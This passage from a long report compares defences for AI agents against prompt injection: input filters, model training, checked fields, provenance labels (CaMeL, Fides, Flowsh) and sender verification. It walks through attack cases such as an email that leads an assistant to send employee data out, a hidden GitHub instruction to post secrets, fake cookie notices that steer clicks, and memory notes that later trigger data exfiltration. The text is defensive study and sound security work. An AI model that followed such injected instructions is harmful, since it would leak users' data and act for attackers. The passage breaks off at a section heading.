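| A test of 1,000,000 messages, half of them malicious | 500,000 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| A day's traffic of 1,000,000 messages | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | About 1% |
| Only the 10,000 messages that day that would lead to a payment or account change | 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |

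The last row assumes that every attack aims at a payment or an account change. If so, the same filter, with the same accuracy, works far better when it screens proposed actions than when it screens everything that arrives. This is a good reason to use a classifier to screen consequential actions, either in addition to incoming content or instead of it.

False alarms are a serious problem on a phone line because the caller is waiting. If the system hangs up on everyone it flags, it turns away about 10,000 honest customers a day. If it passes them to staff instead, at five minutes a call, the staff need more than 800 hours a day to handle them. The staff will also know that almost everyone they speak to is genuine, which makes it harder to spot an impostor.

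On a public reply feed, missed attacks are a bigger problem than false alarms. A bot that wrongly ignores 1% of posts annoys a few people, most of whom can post again. An attacker can also keep posting at almost no cost, often with a public reply to show whether the last attempt worked. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from the failures should do better than that. A filter that stops 99% of attacks is therefore much weaker protection than it sounds for a bot that can spend money.

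### Injection as social engineering

OpenAI has grown sceptical of filters that only look at inputs. Its March 2026 guidance, *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, compares the attacks with social engineering. Early injections were often blunt orders to any AI that read a page, but newer ones look like ordinary business. One email from 2025 posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. Among its routine tasks, it said that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. It worked half the time in tests against ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that an input filter usually misses such a message because spotting it is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context that would expose the lie.

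The guidance uses the example of a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and a sensible company expects some lies to succeed, so it trains its staff but also uses software to cap each customer's refunds. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT. Most attacks it sees try to send private information from a conversation to an outsider, and in most known cases the model refuses because of its training. When the model is persuaded, a separate mechanism called Safe Url checks the outgoing request for information from the conversation. If it finds any, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for approval, or blocks the request.

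So the leading advocate of training no longer relies on it alone, but the remaining case is still strong. A company can improve its agent by switching to a better-trained model, with no new message formats, no labels on its data and no change to what employees may ask for. Guo and colleagues made GPT-5-Mini more resistant to injection without altering the system messages in their tests, and the improvement extended to kinds of attack that the training had not included. Every other control in dispute requires somebody to redesign something or give up some of the agent's flexibility.

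Training helps least when a harmful request looks like a normal one. Even a model that knew exactly which instructions take priority would not have made up for the missing address check at Meta. Training helps more when an agent reads long documents for a user, because an order to send the user's files elsewhere stands out from the task.

Wallace and colleagues expected their model to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks, and in December 2025 OpenAI wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams on the web. The Decoder reported that the company still expects a steady cycle of finding attacks and responding to them to reduce the real risk considerably, but called the comparison with scams misleading. The comparison is too reassuring, because an attacker may be able to repeat one working injection at scale, as with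 Meta's tool, until the developer retrains the model.

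## The case for reducing every input to a few checked fields

Some engineers would keep a stranger's words away from the part of the system that acts, rather than train a model to resist them. In their view, that part should act only on a small set of values, such as an order number or a menu choice, and only after ordinary code has checked them. A language model may still read the message, but only to fill in those values.

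The invoice agent's form would have no field for a bank account, because the agent would look that up in the company's own records. An email asking the company to use a new account would then have no effect.

### Checking form and meaning

Programmers call this technique input validation, and it is much older than language models. MITRE's *CWE-20*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, advises developers to assume that all input is malicious and to "accept known good", which means specifying what an acceptable input looks like and rejecting everything else. A list of forbidden inputs will probably omit at least one that belongs on it.

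The two approaches can look almost the same in code. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, gives two ways to check that a number lies between 0 and 10. One accepts only values from 0 to 10, while the other rejects values below 0 or above 10 and accepts the rest. Both give the same result for every number, but in JavaScript, the example's language, the word "hello" is neither below 0 nor above 10, so the second check accepts it.

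A value can have the right form and still make no sense. MITRE gives the example of "boat", which passes a test for letters but is useless to a program that expects a colour. Often the code also has to consult stored records. SAP, a maker of business software, tells developers to check the status of whatever a request concerns and whether its values are consistent with each other. A well-formed request to cancel an order may still fail because the order has already shipped. The Instagram recovery tool, for example, did not check whether an email address matched the one on file.

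MITRE also advises developers to decode an input before checking it, since an input that looks harmless can become harmful once decoded. In the Grok case, a filter on the original post would have checked only Morse code.

A valid value can still cause problems when a program passes it to another system. The surname O'Brien is valid, but its apostrophe has a special meaning in SQL. Poll, a computer scientist at Radboud University, therefore separates flaws in how a program processes input from flaws in how it forwards input to another system, such as a database. MDN describes validation as only a first line of defence against SQL injection, because the right protection depends on where the value is sent.

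### Input as a formal language

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, turns this advice into a theory of which inputs a program can safely accept. Its founding article, *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011), treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, meaning a set of strings defined by exact rules, called a grammar. The program needs a recogniser, which is code that accepts every string in the language and rejects all others.

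How hard it is to recognise valid input depends on the grammar. A simple machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise an eight-digit order number. Formats that allow lists inside lists need more memory, because the recogniser has to keep track of which lists are still open. For the most powerful languages the problem is undecidable, meaning no program can correctly classify every possible input as valid or invalid. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that designers should give an input format as little computing power as the task allows. For a website that takes database requests from its users, they recommend defining a small safe subset of SQL and accepting nothing else.

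Complicated formats cause a second problem, because two programs may read the same input differently. The article describes a website certificate, the digital document used to verify a site's identity, that listed several names. One common software library returned only the first name, while the Firefox browser of the time accepted the certificate for any site. A check is of little use if the program that acts on the input reads it differently from the program that checked it. Two language models could also read an email differently when one screens it and the other acts on it. If the second model receives only the checked values, it doesn't have to interpret the email.

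*The Tower of Babel*, the home page of the LANGSEC movement, attributes much of the internet's insecurity to improvised input handling. One of the movement's slogans is "Full Recognition Before Processing!" LANGSEC calls a program that does the opposite a shotgun parser. Its checks are scattered among the code that does the work, so it may act on the first half of an input before checking the second. An agent that reads a page, makes a tool call and then reads another page works in much the same way.

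By this standard, an agent that acts on English is very hard to secure, because nobody has a grammar that separates acceptable English requests from unacceptable ones. Sassaman and colleagues hold that a system whose inputs cannot be simply parsed "cannot in practice be made secure". But a model can translate English into a much smaller language that code can recognise completely. Sassaman and colleagues concede that a provably correct parser would make a system much harder to reach, but not impossible to exploit.

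### A reader without powers

The translating model may obey an injected command, so it must not be able to do anything except translate. In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model stores its answers in variables that the privileged model can pass along but not read. This works for summarising an email, since the summary can go straight to the user, but it fails when the next step depends on what the email says.

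In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model send the other model whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance, but not free text. Fides, a system based on origin labels, includes a similar idea in passing, but Jacob and colleagues developed it and built three agents to test it.

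The first agent shops online and judges quality from product reviews, which anyone can write. In the protected version, the quarantined model reads each review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. A reviewer can send only 11 × 11 = 121 different messages to the model that buys, which receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. On 500 shopping requests, the protected agent fully satisfied 22.4% and the ordinary one 21.8%, a negligible difference. An injected review steered the ordinary agent away from the right product in 31.7% of the cases where it would otherwise have chosen it, but never steered the protected agent.

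The second agent arranges meetings by email. Its quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of time slots, each chosen from a fixed set. The protected agent found a suitable time for 91% of 100 simulated pairs, compared with 90% for the unprotected agent. The injected email made the unprotected agent reveal private calendar entries in 63% of conversations, while the protected agent revealed none.

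Fixing software bugs was much harder. For this task, the quarantined model reads the bug report and returns a category of bug, the likely size of the repair and a list of suspicious places in the code, each given as a file number and line numbers. A planning model that has never seen the report then writes three possible repair plans. A judge that has seen the report picks the best plan but can return only its number. The success rate of injected commands fell from 98.9% to zero, but the share of bugs fixed also fell, from 68.3% to 45.0%. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to how much of a bug report's useful information is in ordinary prose.

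Each test used one fixed injection, which would be weak evidence that a trained model or a filter was secure. Here the zeros follow from the design, since a score of 7 cannot contain an instruction. The developer still has to keep the values small. A long list of numbers could encode a sentence, so Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists. A single very long number would need a limit for the same reason.

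Structured data gives much less protection if some fields still hold free text. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, collected 649 attacks that had made an email assistant send unauthorised messages. When the assistant first had to summarise each email as JSON, with fields for the sender, subject, summary and action items, 92 of the attacks (14.18%) still worked, because attackers could get their instructions into the summary. Separating the model that read the emails from the one that could send them reduced this to two (0.31%), and combining both measures stopped every attack. But traces of the injections reached 63.7% of the combined system's summaries, so that result depends on the second model not acting on them. Cheng and Tsao also did not test attacks designed to survive the summarising.

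A restricted type can also carry a dangerous value. A bank account number is a whole number, and if the agent will accept an account number from an email, an attacker doesn't need to inject a command. In *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), code sorts each tool's inputs by what they control. A date or the body of a message may come from outside text. A recipient, an amount or an account must appear in the user's request, or the system asks the user to confirm it. The model can only pick these values from candidates that the code has extracted. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded across 15 models, most of them small, though the body of an outgoing message remained unrestricted. The agents completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without the defence. Xu and colleagues attribute most of that gap to the small models' poor planning.

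### Six ways to build the agent

Type-directed separation belongs to a larger family of designs. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six, all based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that anyone can secure a general-purpose agent with today's models, so every pattern limits what the agent can do.

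The strictest pattern is the action selector. The developer writes a list of permitted actions, some with blanks to fill in. The model reads a request, picks an action from the list and fills in any blanks. Ordinary software then carries out the action and sends the result to the user without passing it back through the model. A customer service chatbot might have three actions: fetch a link to the customer's last order, direct the customer to the settings page for passwords, or direct them to the one for payment details. None of these actions changes a password. The chatbot works like an old telephone menu, except that customers can say what they want in their own words.

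Because the model never reads what the actions return, instructions hidden in a file or web page cannot reach it. A clever customer may still word a message so that the model chooses the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe even when chosen wrongly. The pattern also moves much of the work to the developer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that finds all the tax documents on a computer and moves them to one folder. With a fixed list of commands, it would lose most of the flexible searching that was the reason to use a language model. A chatbot with such a list will also refuse reasonable requests that nobody foresaw.

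The other five patterns allow more, and leave an attacker more to work with.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
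| Dual LLM | A model with tools plans, and a model without tools reads | Corrupt a stored value that the plan later uses |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL, which also tracks where data came from | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's message after turning it into a query, before the model writes a reply | Influence the query, but not the wording of the reply directly |

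### A change of delivery address

Suppose a customer phones a retailer's automated line and asks for a parcel to be sent to their mother's flat instead. They explain that she is sick and they have had to move in with her, that the parcel contains her medicine and that the driver is coming tomorrow. A model with no access to the order system listens to the call and fills in five fields, which ordinary code then checks.

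| Field | Form the code accepts | Check on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One of: change address, track parcel, cancel order, something else | The retailer allows this request by phone |
| Order number | Eight digits | The order exists and has not left the warehouse |
| Postcode | The national pattern | The postcode exists and the retailer delivers there |
| Address | One entry from the official list for that postcode | The carrier accepts parcels of this size there |
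| Delivery date | A date within the next 14 days | The carrier serves that postcode on that day |

If every check succeeds, the system reads the order number, address and date back in a fixed sentence, and the caller presses a key to confirm. This lets the caller catch mistakes in the transcript. The form has no field for the story about the mother, so the story has no effect. The caller also can't talk the system into giving a refund, a discount or another customer's order history, because the form has no way to request them.

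But a thief who finds an order number on a discarded receipt can redirect the parcel without persuading anyone, because the order is real, the address exists and the carrier is free on Thursday. The retailer needs at least one more check, such as a code sent to the phone number already on the account. The thief would then have to get hold of that phone or trick the customer into reading out the code.

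A persuasive caller can also ask for "something else", reach a member of staff and tell the story again. Clorox's account of its help desk suggests what might happen next. If staff can change an address without the same checks, the form protects only the automated part of the service.

Some callers will want to add a note for the driver, such as a request to leave the parcel behind the shed. No list could cover every such note, but the system doesn't need to interpret them. It can store the text and print it for the driver, as long as no model with access to orders reads it later.

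### False but well formed

The thief's request shows the main weakness of this approach. A form restricts what people can ask for, but it doesn't establish that they are entitled to it or telling the truth. The order that emptied Grok's wallet would have fitted a form that accepted only a send command, an amount and a recipient. A trading program that reduced the AP's false post to an event and a place would still have recorded an explosion at the White House.

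Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a mathematical analysis with computer-checked proofs, makes the worst-case assumption that an attacker can choose the quarantined model's answers in the dual LLM pattern. Injected text cannot add a tool call to the plan, but the plan still uses those answers. Restricted types leave the attacker fewer wrong answers to choose from, but they do not ensure that an answer is true. In the shopping test, a hostile reviewer could still cause a score of 0. Taking the median score limits the effect of one such review among many, but not the effect of a large batch of fake reviews. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their definition of prompt injection, so their results of zero do not cover it.

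The other objection is that some tasks need the text itself. Nobody can answer a letter of complaint, or understand an unusual bug, from a handful of numbers. Supporters reply that developers can usually split such tasks, using free text where it can do little harm and checked values for the rest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to a hiring assistant. A privileged model writes a summary with blanks, such as "candidate X has Y more years of experience", and quarantined models read the CVs and fill them in. A candidate can still trick the model reading their CV into overstating their experience, but cannot give it instructions about the other candidates.

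Splitting a task takes work and needs at least two models. Jacob and colleagues tested their bug-fixing form at length before settling on it, and the protected agent still fixed about a third fewer bugs. The case for checked fields is most convincing for payments, address changes and appointments, which companies handled with forms long before they had agents. It is weaker for open-ended work, where it is hard to predict which facts will matter.

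Text that the privileged model never reads can also cause harm later. The meeting agent copies a description from the other person's email into the user's calendar without showing it to the privileged model. This is safe until another agent reads the calendar. When a quarantined model drafts a reply to an email, an injection can make it hide private information in the draft, so the developer should give that model only the information the reply needs.

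## The case for labelling data by origin and blocking unsafe flows

The meeting agent's calendar entry is risky because nothing in the calendar shows that a stranger wrote the description. Some security researchers would label the text with its source and keep that label attached wherever the text goes. They assume that an attacker can fool any model, so they don't rely on the model to notice an injected command. Their systems record the provenance of every value (where it came from and what has happened to it since) and apply fixed rules about which sources may influence which actions.

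### Two models from the 1970s

In 1976 Dorothy Denning published a lattice model of secure information flow, intended mainly to stop programs from leaking secrets. Each piece of data belongs to a security class. A result computed from several inputs belongs to a class at least as restrictive as the class of each input, so adding a public number to a secret one gives a secret number. The classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least restrictive class that covers both.

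Kenneth Biba's 1977 model concerns integrity, or how far data can be trusted. Under its strict policy, a program may not read data less trusted than itself or write to data more trusted. The program that pays a company's bills could not read a stranger's email, and the program that reads the email could not change the payment records. A milder version, the low-water-mark policy, lets a program read anything but lowers the program's trust level to that of the least trusted data it has read.

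Under the low-water-mark policy, an agent would lose its ability to make payments as soon as it read a public post. Dongol proved a similar result for agents that follow a plan fixed in advance. If software outside the model permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, no later than the agent's first untrusted read, then an injection that triggers a single call cannot leak anything the agent would not have revealed if it had ignored the injection. The timing matters because an agent that reads an email, looks up a secret and only then loses its ability to send messages can still leak the secret before that last step. A drawback is that the agent can no longer reply to the email it has just read.

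### The rule, and a bill to pay

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, adapt Denning's rule to agents. In a simplified notation, let P(x) be the set of sources that contributed to an item x. If the agent derives a new item from the inputs b₁ to bₙ, then

P(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = P(b₁) ∪ … ∪ P(bₙ).

Copying, translating or summarising a text can add sources to this set but never remove one. Now let T(a) be the set of sources trusted for an action a. The system carries out the action only if

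P(a) ⊆ T(a),

where P(a) includes every source that influenced either the choice of the action or its details. Maloyan and Namiot use one trusted set for all consequential actions. A finer policy could have a different set for each action, or for each detail of an action, so that an electricity company can supply the amount of its bill but not the account that receives the money.

An agent might read the public replies to a company's post and summarise the complaints. One reply contains a bank account number and an instruction to pay it. Later in the same conversation, an employee asks the agent to pay this month's rent. The amount and the landlord's account number are in the company's records. Under the policy, both the employee and the records are trusted sources for payments. But the model chose the payment after reading the whole conversation, including the reply, so the stranger who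 wrote the reply is also a source of that choice.

| What the agent does | Sources that influenced the payment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the account in the stranger's reply | Employee, records, stranger | Blocked |
| Pays the landlord's account in the conversation that contains the reply | Employee, records, stranger | Blocked |
| Pays the landlord's account in a new conversation | Employee, records | Allowed |
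| Pays the landlord's account after the system has kept the reply out of the planning model's view | Employee, records | Allowed |

The second row is a false alarm. The payment was correct, but the system cannot reliably determine whether the reply affected the model's choice, so it has to treat the choice as affected. Most of the designs below are meant to avoid such false alarms while still blocking the payment in the first row.

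Untrusted data sometimes has to become trusted. For example, a landlord may change banks, and an employee might confirm the new account by calling the number on file. Marking data as trusted after a check is called endorsement. A careless endorsement removes the protection for everything that depends on the data, so *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) makes endorsement an explicit command in a programming language for agents. A reviewer can then search a program for every place where it happens. Garby and colleagues also proved that endorsing data does not weaken the separate protection for secrets.

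Labels can protect secrets in much the same way. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labelling each document with its permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The agent can send the summary to Bob, but an injected command cannot make it send the summary to Ann.

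### Writing the plan before reading the data

The dual LLM pattern avoids the false alarm by keeping untrusted text away from the privileged model, which does the planning. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that also shows where the pattern falls short. An agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The privileged model requests the channel's messages, and the system stores them in a variable without showing them to that model. The quarantined model extracts Bob's address into a second variable. The privileged model then tells the system to send the message to whatever address the second variable holds.

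An instruction hidden in the channel cannot make the agent send a second message. But anyone who can post in the channel can falsely claim that Bob has a new address, and the agent will send the intended message there.

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, adds labels to deal with this problem. Its privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For an electricity bill that arrives by email, the program might look like this:

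```
bill = latest_email(sender="electricity company")
amount = ask_quarantined_model("How much is due?", bill)
pay(account=account_on_file("electricity company"), amount=amount)
```

An ordinary software interpreter runs the program line by line. It calls the quarantined model like any other function and stores the answer. It also attaches two labels to every value, one for the sources it came from and one for who may read it, and carries them over to anything computed from that value. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and either allows the call or refuses it with a reason. A policy for payments could accept an amount from the electricity company's email but an account number only from the employee or the company's records. An injected line in the bill could then change the amount, but not the recipient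 or the number of payments.

Planning everything in advance is hard because the privileged model must write code to handle results it will never see. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to describe the exact format of each tool's output before their agents worked reasonably well. Some tasks can't be planned in advance at all. If an employee says "do whatever the landlord's email asks", the plan is in the email, which the privileged model isn't allowed to read. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) regard this as a fundamental limit of the dual-model approach. Supporters of the approach can reply that attackers hope for exactly this kind of request, but employees also have good reasons to make it.

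CaMeL also checks its policies only when the program reaches a tool call. A long security investigation might reach its last step, disconnecting a computer from the network, before a check reveals that nobody obtained the required approval. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole program before it starts. It maps every path the program could take and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as one that sends a payment to a recipient from an untrusted source. If it finds one, it passes that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT rejects some safe plans.

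### Fides and its successors

Fides, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the agent choose one action at a time, as usual. The conversation has a label. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the planning model the variable's name instead. The model still sees any trusted parts of the result and can pass the variable to another tool, where the contents keep their label. A policy can therefore require that trusted sources determine whether to send a message and to whom, while allowing untrusted text in the body.

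The planning model often needs information from the hidden text. Suppose a user asks it to check the last three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planning model uses Fides to send a quarantined model a yes-or-no question, then reads the answer. Fides labels the answer as untrusted but also records that it can only be yes or no, and a policy may accept it for that reason. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planning model reading it. An attacker can get a fake meeting added this way, but cannot make the agent do anything else.

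Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With Fides but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, because the planning model could still read text that Fides had hidden from it. With the checks, none succeeded. However, the researchers labelled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company labelling its own data can't know which fields future attacks will use.

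In May 2026 Microsoft released Fides as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A public report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a comment. The agent may read the file, but doing so marks the rest of the run as private, and the comment tool accepts only public data. Another tool, which changes files, is blocked while untrusted text is in the conversation. Developers can set the system to send blocked calls to a person, who can approve them.

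The release treats unlabelled data sources as trusted and public by default. This makes Fides easier to adopt, but one forgotten label can let an attack through without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse the default. Maloyan and Namiot's design already denies any consequential action that depends on data of unknown origin.

Labelling every source and writing a policy for every tool is a lot of work. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) try to avoid it in *Agent-Sentry* by learning what normal behaviour looks like. The agent reports where each argument of a tool call came from, and the system compares the pattern with those of earlier, legitimate runs. If the pattern is ambiguous, the system checks sensitive values against a list of known values from trusted sources, and a language model judges any remaining cases. Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that had worked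 on the benchmarks' agents. But an injection may already have fooled the agent that reports the sources, and it might also fool the model that judges the remaining cases. Agent-Sentry is therefore closer to a well-informed filter than to a system like Fides, whose labels come from software outside the model.

Many agents can also run shell commands, lines of text that start programs on a computer. A policy can check a payment before it happens because a payment's effects are known in advance. But one shell command may start several other programs, and nobody can reliably predict everything they will read and change. Flowsh, which Kim, Trampert and colleagues describe in *FLOWSH* (November 2026), therefore monitors the command while it runs. It confines the command to a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records every file and network response that the command reads. It then applies the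 labels of all these inputs to whatever the command produces.

Flowsh holds a command's file changes in a temporary layer, and applies them after the command finishes if the policy allows it or the user agrees. It checks each network request before sending it, because the data cannot be taken back afterwards. In tests, the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote after reading an injection, and no attack succeeded. This test suits a defence that assumes the model can be fooled, because the result does not depend on how persuasive the injection was.

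### "If the email says urgent"

An employee might tell the agent to pay invoices on Fridays, but to pay them immediately if the email says the matter is urgent. Whoever writes the email then chooses between the two payment dates. The supplier, amount and account may come from trusted records, so a check on those values finds nothing wrong. Computer scientists call this influence an implicit flow, because the email affects the action without any of its text becoming part of it.

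The strict approach is to give everything inside a branch the label of the condition that led there. CaMeL can do this, but Garby and colleagues found a case it misses. In a simplified version of their example, a program starts with the value "rich" and erases it if a customer's secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that erases the value. CaMeL updates a label only when a line runs, so the value keeps its public label and a later line can send it to anyone, even though it now reveals that the balance is high.

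A second leak occurred outside the program. CaMeL retries failed plans, and a secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt. Each attempt reveals at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, but an attacker who can cause enough attempts could recover the whole secret.

In Fides, Costa and colleagues chose not to track secrets through conditions. If they had, the agent could do almost nothing visible to outsiders after reading anything confidential. Garby and colleagues instead designed a language in which every value has a label and every step of the computation updates it. They gave a computer-checked proof that its programs have noninterference, which roughly means that changing a secret input cannot change anything an outsider sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Dongol considers this too strict for many useful agents, and gives the example of an assistant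 that tells people when its user is free. The assistant has to reveal something about the calendar, so a developer would need to write an exception.

Conditions cause even more trouble for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these agents. The planning model can't see the screen, so its plans have to cover cookie notices, login pages and failed clicks. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. An attacker can draw a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent will click on it because the plan includes a step for closing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

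Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested branch steering in 74 attack scenarios in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. The attack succeeded 87.8% of the time against the adapted CaMeL, compared with 90.5% against an agent that plans as it goes. The adapted version lacked CaMeL's policies on data, which are hard to write for clicks because the same click can open a preview on one page and submit a payment on another. The test therefore shows that a fixed plan without such policies helps little against this attack.

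The researchers' system, COBRA, sets limits for each branch before the agent sees any web page. These limits restrict which sites the branch may contact and, where a site's operations are known, which ones it may use and with what values. COBRA applies them to the web requests that a click produces, not to the click itself. If the user's permission for an action depends on a condition that only untrusted content could settle, COBRA asks the user before starting. None of the attacks in the researchers' benchmark succeeded against COBRA.

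With similar limits, the branch for urgent invoices could pay only suppliers on file, and only up to a set amount. However, COBRA does not determine whether a condition is true, so if the employee has agreed to rely on the email for that, a supplier could still get paid early by writing "urgent".

### Labels lost in rewriting

Older software for tracking data follows exact copies from one place in a computer's memory to another. This doesn't work inside a language model, which may summarise a text, translate it or just take it into account. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes a web page with a hidden request to rewrite a confidential patient note in an analyst's style and include it in a research memo. The memo reveals the patient's illness, but a search for phrases from the note would find nothing.

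Fides and the design by Maloyan and Namiot handle this by attaching the labels of everything a model has read to everything it writes. Rewording therefore can't remove a label, which is why the rule produced a false alarm over the rent.

NeuroTaint, a system by Cai and colleagues, analyses the logs of finished runs to find which sources influenced an agent's tool calls. It first compares the contents of a tool call with earlier sources by meaning. If it finds no similarity, it replaces a suspect source with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have made the call. Across 400 scenarios, it found 93.5% of the cases in which data from a source had influenced a sensitive action, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct.

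Fides did much worse in the same test, but Cai and colleagues used a version that follows known routes between tools. The original gives each new tool call the label of the whole conversation, so it would catch many of the cases this version missed. NeuroTaint can help a company trace a bad payment to the web page that caused it, but it cannot block the payment. If a live system used NeuroTaint's estimates in place of cautious labels, an attacker would only need to find one flow it misses.

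Labels can also disappear when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. The applicant database contained an injected command. The coordinating agent's planning model never saw it, but its program pasted the summary, including the command, into a message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the message as a request from its user, so its planning model read the command and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider, even though all three agents had followed their own rules.

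The remedy is to split each message that agents send one another into two parts. One contains instructions and may not depend on the output of any tool. The other contains labelled data, which the receiving agent's planning model can use but not read. In the researchers' tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded against unprotected agents, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with the split messages. The attacks that succeeded against agents with their own CaMeL all used messages between agents.

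Similarly, if Grok's post had carried a label naming the stranger as a source, Bankrbot could have refused to act on it. But the two bots belonged to different companies and communicated through a public social network, where posts have no field for such a label. Labels are therefore most useful inside a system that one organisation controls, where the same software can attach, update and check them.

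### Text that waits in memory

An agent that saves notes can act on a stranger's text long after reading it. Maloyan and Namiot call this a sleeper channel. In their main example, an email recommends a daily "health check" for the user's computer and includes a web address an attacker controls. The agent saves a summary of the email. Days later the user says, "set up that daily health-check we got the email about". The agent retrieves the summary and schedules a daily job that sends data to the attacker's address.

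The user did ask for the job, so checking who gave the order would find nothing wrong. Warning the model didn't help much either. Maloyan and Namiot showed a model the stored note, marked as external content, and a security notice, then made the user's request. In 19 of 20 trials, the model scheduled the job with the attacker's address. This was a small test of one unnamed model, but it had little reason to refuse a job the user had requested.

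The design records the email's sender as a source of the note, and then of the scheduled job. Because the sender is not trusted, the system creates the job only if the user approves it. The approval covers one exact action, including the web address, and the agent can use it only once, before it expires. The approval must arrive through a separate device that the model cannot write to, because otherwise an injection could get the model to produce it.

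So far this approach is mostly a design. Maloyan and Namiot wrote the code that decides whether to allow an action and connected it to five of the ten checkpoints they consider necessary, using simplified stand-ins for parts of a real agent. They have not yet tested it in normal use or against attackers who adapt to it. Flowsh has one part working. It stores labels with the files themselves, so a file that an agent downloads today will still count as untrusted when another session opens it next month.

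### What the labels guarantee

If the labels are right and every consequential action goes through the check, untrusted data cannot add an action to the plan or supply a value that the policy reserves for trusted sources. This holds however cleverly an attacker words an injection, which no amount of training can guarantee. Untrusted data can still affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, unless the policy forbids it, and can supply any value that the policy does not restrict.

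The guarantee does not cover mistakes by the planning model. If the employee asks to pay the March rent and the model writes a program that pays April's, every label will be correct and the payment will go through. A bad policy can also undo the protection. For example, a developer tired of false alarms may add so many exceptions that an attacker can use one.

The guarantee doesn't cover false content either. Costa and colleagues note that an email can still make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent will then send as planned. The system can require trusted sources for the summary too, but then it can't summarise email from outsiders. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an action from what justifies it, and points out that a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Labels record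 influence, so a perfect record of where an electricity bill came from doesn't show whether the company read the meter correctly.

A trusted source can also be wrong or under someone else's control. If a trading program had trusted the AP's account in April 2013, correctly labelling the false report as coming from that account would not have stopped the program from selling.

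## The case for verifying who sent a command and what they may order

A label of origin helps only if the system can verify the source. A program that acts on the finance director's emails must be able to distinguish them from forgeries. Some engineers, particularly in telephony and payments, would make verifying the sender the main control. In their view, most harmful actions happen because a system has acted for someone without authority. The person who emptied Grok's wallet had no right to its tokens, the Instagram attackers did not own the accounts, and the caller to Clorox's help desk was, by Clorox's account, posing as an employee. A system could have refused all three without assessing the wording of their requests.

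A command should carry proof of who sent it and proof that the sender is allowed to order that action. Phone companies and social networks provide some proof of identity but almost none of permission. New payment schemes for AI agents try to provide both.

### Spoofed numbers and signed calls

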